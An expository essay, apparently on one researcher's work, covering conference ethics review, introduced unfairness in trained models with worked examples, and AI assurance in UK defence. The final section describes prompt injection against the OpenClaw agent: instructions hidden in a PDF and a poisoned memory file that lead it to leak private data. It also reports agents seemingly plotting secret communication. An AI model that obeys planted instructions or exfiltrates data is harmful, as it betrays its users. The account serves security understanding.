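NeurIPS added a code of ethics in 2023. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) reports 502 flagged papers, or 3.77% of submissions, compared with 474 (4.37%) in 2022. The share may have fallen because authors became more careful, or because reviewers became more selective about what they flagged.

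The code remains part of the NeurIPS handbook for 2026. NeurIPS has also become stricter about including the checklist, and its guidelines now warn that a paper without it will be rejected before review. Authors can still fill it in without thinking about it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial in which a language model checked authors' answers for 234 papers. More than 70% of the authors surveyed found it useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or answers. However, these authors had volunteered, and improving a checklist answer doesn't necessarily improve the research.

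ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. ICLR asked authors to acknowledge a code of ethics but did not require a discussion in every paper.

By early 2024 ICML had introduced a mandatory impact statement, much like the one NeurIPS had dropped. Hullman reported that ICML also supplied a stock sentence for authors with nothing particular to add, which says that there are "many potential societal consequences" but that none needs highlighting. ICML warned authors to consider whether their work deserved more, because the sentence would be visible if someone later flagged the paper. The stock sentence spares theorists a pointless exercise, but it also makes it easy for other authors to avoid discussing the consequences of their work.

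Srikumar, Ashurst and their co-authors suggested that venues begin with voluntary schemes, which give authors less reason to game the process. They also called for more research on what works and for regular meetings where organisers could compare results. Voluntary schemes have a drawback, since far fewer NeurIPS authors discussed societal impacts once the statement was optional.

### Who took responsibility in 2021?

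Some authors in 2021 attributed possible harm to misuse. Liu and colleagues read 231 impact statements, of which 33 mentioned malicious users and 41 mentioned uses outside the intended setting. Eighteen claimed that theoretical work had no societal impact. The researchers suggested that writing these statements might backfire, because authors who write that consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly.

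Ethics reviewers asked for changes to a paper's text more often than changes to the research. Of 96 reviews, 64 recommended adding material and six recommended removing some. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 26 asked for steps towards reducing it. The sample excludes 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews were private, so it may miss the most serious disputes.

Individual authors are sometimes the wrong people to hold responsible. During ethics review, one team explained that it had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset MIT had withdrawn because it contained derogatory labels, "simply because" an earlier paper had used it. The team agreed to replace it. An ethics reviewer of a different paper argued that the use of established but questionable datasets was not a matter for "a single set of authors". A conference-wide policy on datasets would deal with such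 cases more consistently than separate requests to each team.

### Should authors consult experts first?

In 2024, Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts by citing existing critical research, which would reduce what each author has to do under the rule. Hullman argued that critics have less incentive than authors to say as little as possible. Authors also often write the related work section early, so discussing impacts there might alert them to a problem while they could still change the project.

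Priyanka Nanayakkara, who led the study of 300 impact statements, responded to a draft by pointing out that the rule was based on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone uses their work. Hullman accepted that authors know the details best but thought the assumption left out their incentives and training.

Authors have the most reason to reflect for themselves when their work is new, because critics can't have written about the method yet. An author who relies on the literature may cite a general paper on bias and miss a risk specific to the method. The commenter who had predicted copied citations also expected a rush to publish the standard critique of each technique, and expected authors to keep citing that critique after better ones appeared.

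In 2021, the Partnership on AI had already proposed that authors cite existing work for risks that a whole field shares and discuss the risks their own contribution adds. A small improvement in face recognition might need one sentence and a good reference, while a new way to identify people from their gait would need a longer discussion. This keeps the main advantage of Hullman's proposal without asking critics to anticipate every invention. The Partnership acknowledged that it gives authors a reason to understate how new their work is, but researchers who want their papers accepted have a stronger reason to overstate it.

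## How can trained systems turn out unfair, and how are they checked before use?

Machine learning systems can learn unfairness from their training data. If recruiters favoured men in the past, a model that learns from their decisions will probably favour men too. Training can also widen a small gap between groups, or create one where the data had none. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, called this introduced unfairness and worked out when it can arise.

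### What the model adds

Their analysis covers models that learn to predict an outcome from past examples. The outcome recorded in each example is called the label, and the information used to predict it, such as an applicant's degree, is called a feature. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as gender, race or age. The loss function sets the penalty for a wrong prediction, and training tries to minimize the average penalty. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

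To measure what a model adds, the group compared the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels, ignoring which group is ahead:

introduced total variation = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|

A positive result means the model has widened the gap, and a negative result means the model has narrowed it. A perfectly accurate model scores zero because its predictions match the labels.

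Suppose an employer wants to predict who will pass a hiring test and knows only each applicant's degree. In the paper's example, 80% of men have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, and the proportions are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

If the loss function is squared error (the square of the difference between prediction and outcome), the best prediction is the pass rate, 0.51 for a mathematician and 0.49 for a statistician. The gap in predictions between men and women is again 0.012, so the model adds nothing to the gap in the labels. Suppose instead that the model must output "pass" or "fail" and every wrong answer carries the same penalty. The lowest expected penalty comes from passing every mathematician and failing every statistician. The model then predicts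 a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, so training has added 0.588 to the gap of 0.012 in the labels.

This measure is more lenient than equalised odds, a common fairness criterion which requires that predictions do not depend on gender among people with the same actual outcome. For pass/fail outcomes, a model that satisfies equalised odds cannot have positive introduced variation. The squared-error model above does not satisfy equalised odds, but it adds no gap.

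### When training rewards a wider gap

Ashurst and colleagues proved that a causal graph allows introduced variation exactly when at least one feature is statistically linked to the sensitive attribute and still helps to predict the label once the model has all its other features. If no useful feature is linked to gender, the best predictor can ignore gender-linked information, and its average prediction will be the same for men and women. When such a feature exists, some set of probabilities on the graph will make even the best possible predictor widen the gap between men and women. Most realistic graphs probably meet these conditions, since many useful facts about people are correlated with gender, race or age.

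Squared error belongs to a class of loss functions for which the best prediction is the average label of people with the same features. Under these losses, introduced variation also requires that the model does not have the sensitive attribute as a feature, and that knowing it would improve the predictions. The hiring example does not meet the last condition, because once the employer knows an applicant's degree, knowing their gender does not help predict the test result.

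Giving the model the attribute therefore removes the incentive. If gender is a feature, the model averages women's labels separately from men's. Its average prediction for each gender then equals that gender's average label, so the gap between women and men is the same in the predictions as in the labels. Without gender, the model has to pool women and men who share the same features, so its predictions for each group partly reflect the other group's labels.

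In the paper's music example, this happens even though the labels have no gender gap. A model uses an initial test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Half the women and half the men have high aptitude. Of those with high aptitude, 95% pass the final test, compared with 5% of everyone else, so men and women pass at the same rate. But the initial test is biased, because all the high-aptitude men pass it and only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude people of either gender, 5% pass it.

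Overall, 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test. An all-or-nothing model predicts that exactly these people will pass the final one, which creates a gap of 0.05. Squared error only reduces it to about 0.04, unless the model also knows each student's gender. The probabilities in the example give these best predictions:

| Initial test | Gender not given | Gender given: women | Gender given: men |
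|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |

When gender is left out of the model's inputs, its predictions average 0.48 for women and 0.52 for men. When gender is included, the model can take into account that a woman who failed is more likely than a man who failed to have high aptitude, and both averages are 0.5. This is a problem for "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model cannot discriminate on an attribute it is not given as an input.

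### How far the remedy goes

Equal averages don't guarantee fair treatment of individuals. A woman who passed the initial test gets 0.903 instead of 0.905 once the model knows her gender. The difference is tiny, but she could reasonably object to losing anything because she is a woman.

Cut-offs are a bigger practical problem. If the music school admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, it admits exactly the people who passed the initial test, whether or not the model knew their gender, and the gap is 0.05 again. Ashurst and colleagues point out that accepting each person with a probability equal to their prediction would preserve the equal averages, but few schools or employers would want to explain a random rejection to an applicant. The problem does not arise when the decision is an amount, such as an insurance payout.

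The theorems also concern the best possible predictor, and real models may fall well short of it because of limited data or poor design. A graph can rule out an incentive to widen the gap, but confirming one requires the actual probabilities. To see how often the problem arises, the group generated random six-variable models that met the conditions. With all-or-nothing loss, 20% of 1,000 models had introduced variation above 0.01. With the better-behaved losses and their stricter conditions, 16% of another 1,000 did. So the effect is not a rare exception, but random probabilities are a poor guide to how common it is in actual hiring or lending.

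### When a fair-looking path carries bias

The overall gap in outcomes between groups is sometimes the wrong measure of unfairness. In the 1970s, researchers investigating an alleged sex bias in graduate admissions at Berkeley treated a direct effect of gender on the decision as unfair, but an effect through the applicant's choice of department as fair. An auditor might try to check a trained model in the same way, by tracing each path on the causal graph from gender to the prediction and judging whether it is acceptable.

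Ashurst and colleagues constructed an example of how a trained model can turn out unfair. Human reviewers score job applicants, valuing maths and statistics degrees equally at 5 points each, but then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model is trained on these scores using squared error, but is given only the applicants' degrees. Since 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, the best predictions are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics.

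Gender affects the prediction only through the degree. The model penalises statistics because more women study it, even though the degree looks like a legitimate criterion. If the two subjects are equally popular, being a woman instead of a man lowers the chance of having a maths degree by 0.6. Multiplying this by the 1.2-point difference between the degrees gives an effect of 0.72 points. In the reviewers' own scores, gender has no effect through the degree.

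Introduced total variation does not detect this. The reviewers' scores differ by 2 points between men and women and the model's by only 0.72, so the measure is −1.28 and the model looks like an improvement. Giving the model the applicant's gender would not help, because it would then predict 6 for men and 4 for women, fully reproducing the reviewers' prejudice. Adding the sensitive attribute is a remedy only when the labels are fair, so someone must first decide whether they are.

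The same penalty can arise when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose the reviewers reward coding experience instead of gender, and more men have it. If the model isn't given data on coding experience, it will again mark down statisticians. This matters for methods that make a model fairer by blocking the paths that people consider unfair, because the blocked effect may reappear on a path they consider fair.

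### Fairness without demographic data

Both the measure and the remedy require developers to know who belongs to which group. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners for *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand* and found that they often lacked the demographic data they needed to detect bias. Privacy law restricts the collection of such data, and it is unclear whether anti-discrimination law allows a decision-making system to use it, even to make the decisions fairer.

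Ashurst and Adrian Weller reviewed the alternatives in *Fairness without demographic data* (2023), a survey cited in later work, including *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), on estimating fairness from incomplete data. Much of the research in this area relies on proxies, which are facts used to guess the missing attribute. The UK government's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023) gives the example of inferring gender from a forename, and warns that accuracy depends heavily on the name and context. It also considers intermediaries that would hold demographic data for companies, but finds none offering this service in the UK.

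A proxy can partly substitute for demographic data. In the music example, a guess at gender that is right nine times out of ten, with errors unrelated to ability, would cut the gap from about 0.04 to 0.015. But guessing gender from forenames is an easy case, and guessing someone's race or religion without asking is intrusive in itself. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), most fairness methods still assume complete demographic data.

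### Checking systems in defence and security

Organisations that buy AI also face the problem of checking a system that someone else trained. British police forces, for example, needed to know how accurate and biased live facial recognition was before they rolled it out. They outsourced the testing to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

Such tests are part of AI assurance, the subject of a January 2026 briefing paper by Karner and colleagues, which Ashurst co-wrote in her security role at the Turing. They use the term for processes that check, throughout a system's life, whether it does what its makers promise and nothing it shouldn't, respects the values of the organisation using it, and is legal and appropriate in its setting. They reviewed government guidance and public information about the market, and held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers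 between August and October 2025.

The study found large differences between organisations. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when few outside firms offered assurance, and still do most of it themselves. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released a tool called Bailo that stores models with their documentation and puts each through a technical review and a policy review. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in defence but called its AI assurance "nascent". Police forces had no standard approach, and some worried about depending on the few companies already vetted.

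Demand for outside checks comes partly from a shortage of skilled staff and partly from distrust of suppliers, who otherwise mark their own homework. Several barriers hold the market back:

- **Secrecy.** Assurance firms often cannot see the training data or learn how the customer will use the system, and many projects require security clearance.
- **Vague standards.** Guidance asks for "safe" or "responsible" AI without specifying what a system must achieve. No certification scheme shows buyers which assurance firms are competent, and the bodies that might run one may lack knowledge of defence.
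- **Money.** Short contracts deter small firms, and procurement is slow. One interviewee said that if the government buys models as it buys tanks, "you'll get one model a decade".
- **Confusion.** Some buyers think assurance means narrow technical testing, and others a paperwork exercise. Some assume that any system they buy has already been through it.

Secrecy particularly hinders the fairness checks described above. To measure introduced variation, an assessor needs the model's predictions, the true labels and each person's group. An outside assessor without this data could still draw a causal graph from expert knowledge, but could only use it to rule problems out.

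Karner and colleagues recommend turning broad principles into detailed benchmarks, certifying assurance providers, and training the officials who buy AI. They also suggest multi-year partnerships, a central hub to direct organisations to suitable help, and trials of outside assurers on low-risk uses. In one model they describe, the government sets the thresholds, suppliers test against them, and the government or another third party validates the result. This seems the most promising option because it uses suppliers' staff and equipment without letting suppliers judge their own products.

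Fifteen interviews can identify barriers but can't show how common they are or which matters most. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in a larger market. Some interviewees thought outsourcing would be cheaper than building test facilities in-house, but the paper gives no cost comparison. It cites estimates that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall.

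The diagnosis matches other accounts. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which the paper builds on, had already counted more than 524 companies in the market. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported demand for assurance but no profession yet able to deliver it credibly. techUK represents technology companies, so it is not neutral either. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) also recommends growing a trusted assurance market.

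Three days after the briefing paper came out, the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement*). Karner and colleagues, who assess public testing laboratories as one option, warn that such a laboratory can become a bottleneck. They add that a laboratory without a focus on defence may test commercial models in isolation and miss the risks of building them into larger systems.

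### Agents in the hands of their users

Assurance depends on some organisation being responsible for deploying the system. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers, had no such organisation. In *Agentic AI in the Wild*, which CETaS first published in February 2026, Ardi Janjeva, Ashurst and Rick Hennessy argued that OpenClaw's users added to its risks, sometimes on purpose.

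OpenClaw connects a language model to a person's files, email and messaging accounts. It remembers earlier sessions, suggests actions unprompted and can often run any command on the machine. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for agents that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can act in the world. An attacker can hide instructions in a PDF. When the user asks for a summary, the agent may follow those instructions and send private data to the attacker. The security company Zenity Labs showed that an attacker could also corrupt OpenClaw's memory file, so that the agent kept leaking data after the malicious document was gone.

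Moltbook, a social network for these agents, drew wide attention when the agents appeared to found a religion and plot to communicate in secret. Much of this was the work of people who had given their agents provocative prompts or posted while pretending to be agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but an investigation found only 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents each. The site also had real security problems. Its creator had relied entirely on AI to write the code, and a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

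Janjeva and colleagues attribute risky behaviour to mischief as well as ignorance and malice. Some users wanted to see the world's media react to agents making lobster puns. The authors argue that such stunts can lead the public to overestimate or underestimate the risks of agents. The faked posts support the point about mischief. But the analysis is a short commentary on other people's investigations, and it doesn't measure how much each motive contributed or how public opinion changed.

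Users can protect themselves by running OpenClaw on a separate computer or giving it a spare phone number. But an agent can't manage someone's email without access to it, so these precautions remove much of the reason for having an agent. The analysis favours systems that are secure by default, which would protect people who don't know the risks. Defaults are less effective when people deliberately change the settings, and according to OpenClaw's own documentation, no setup is "perfectly secure".
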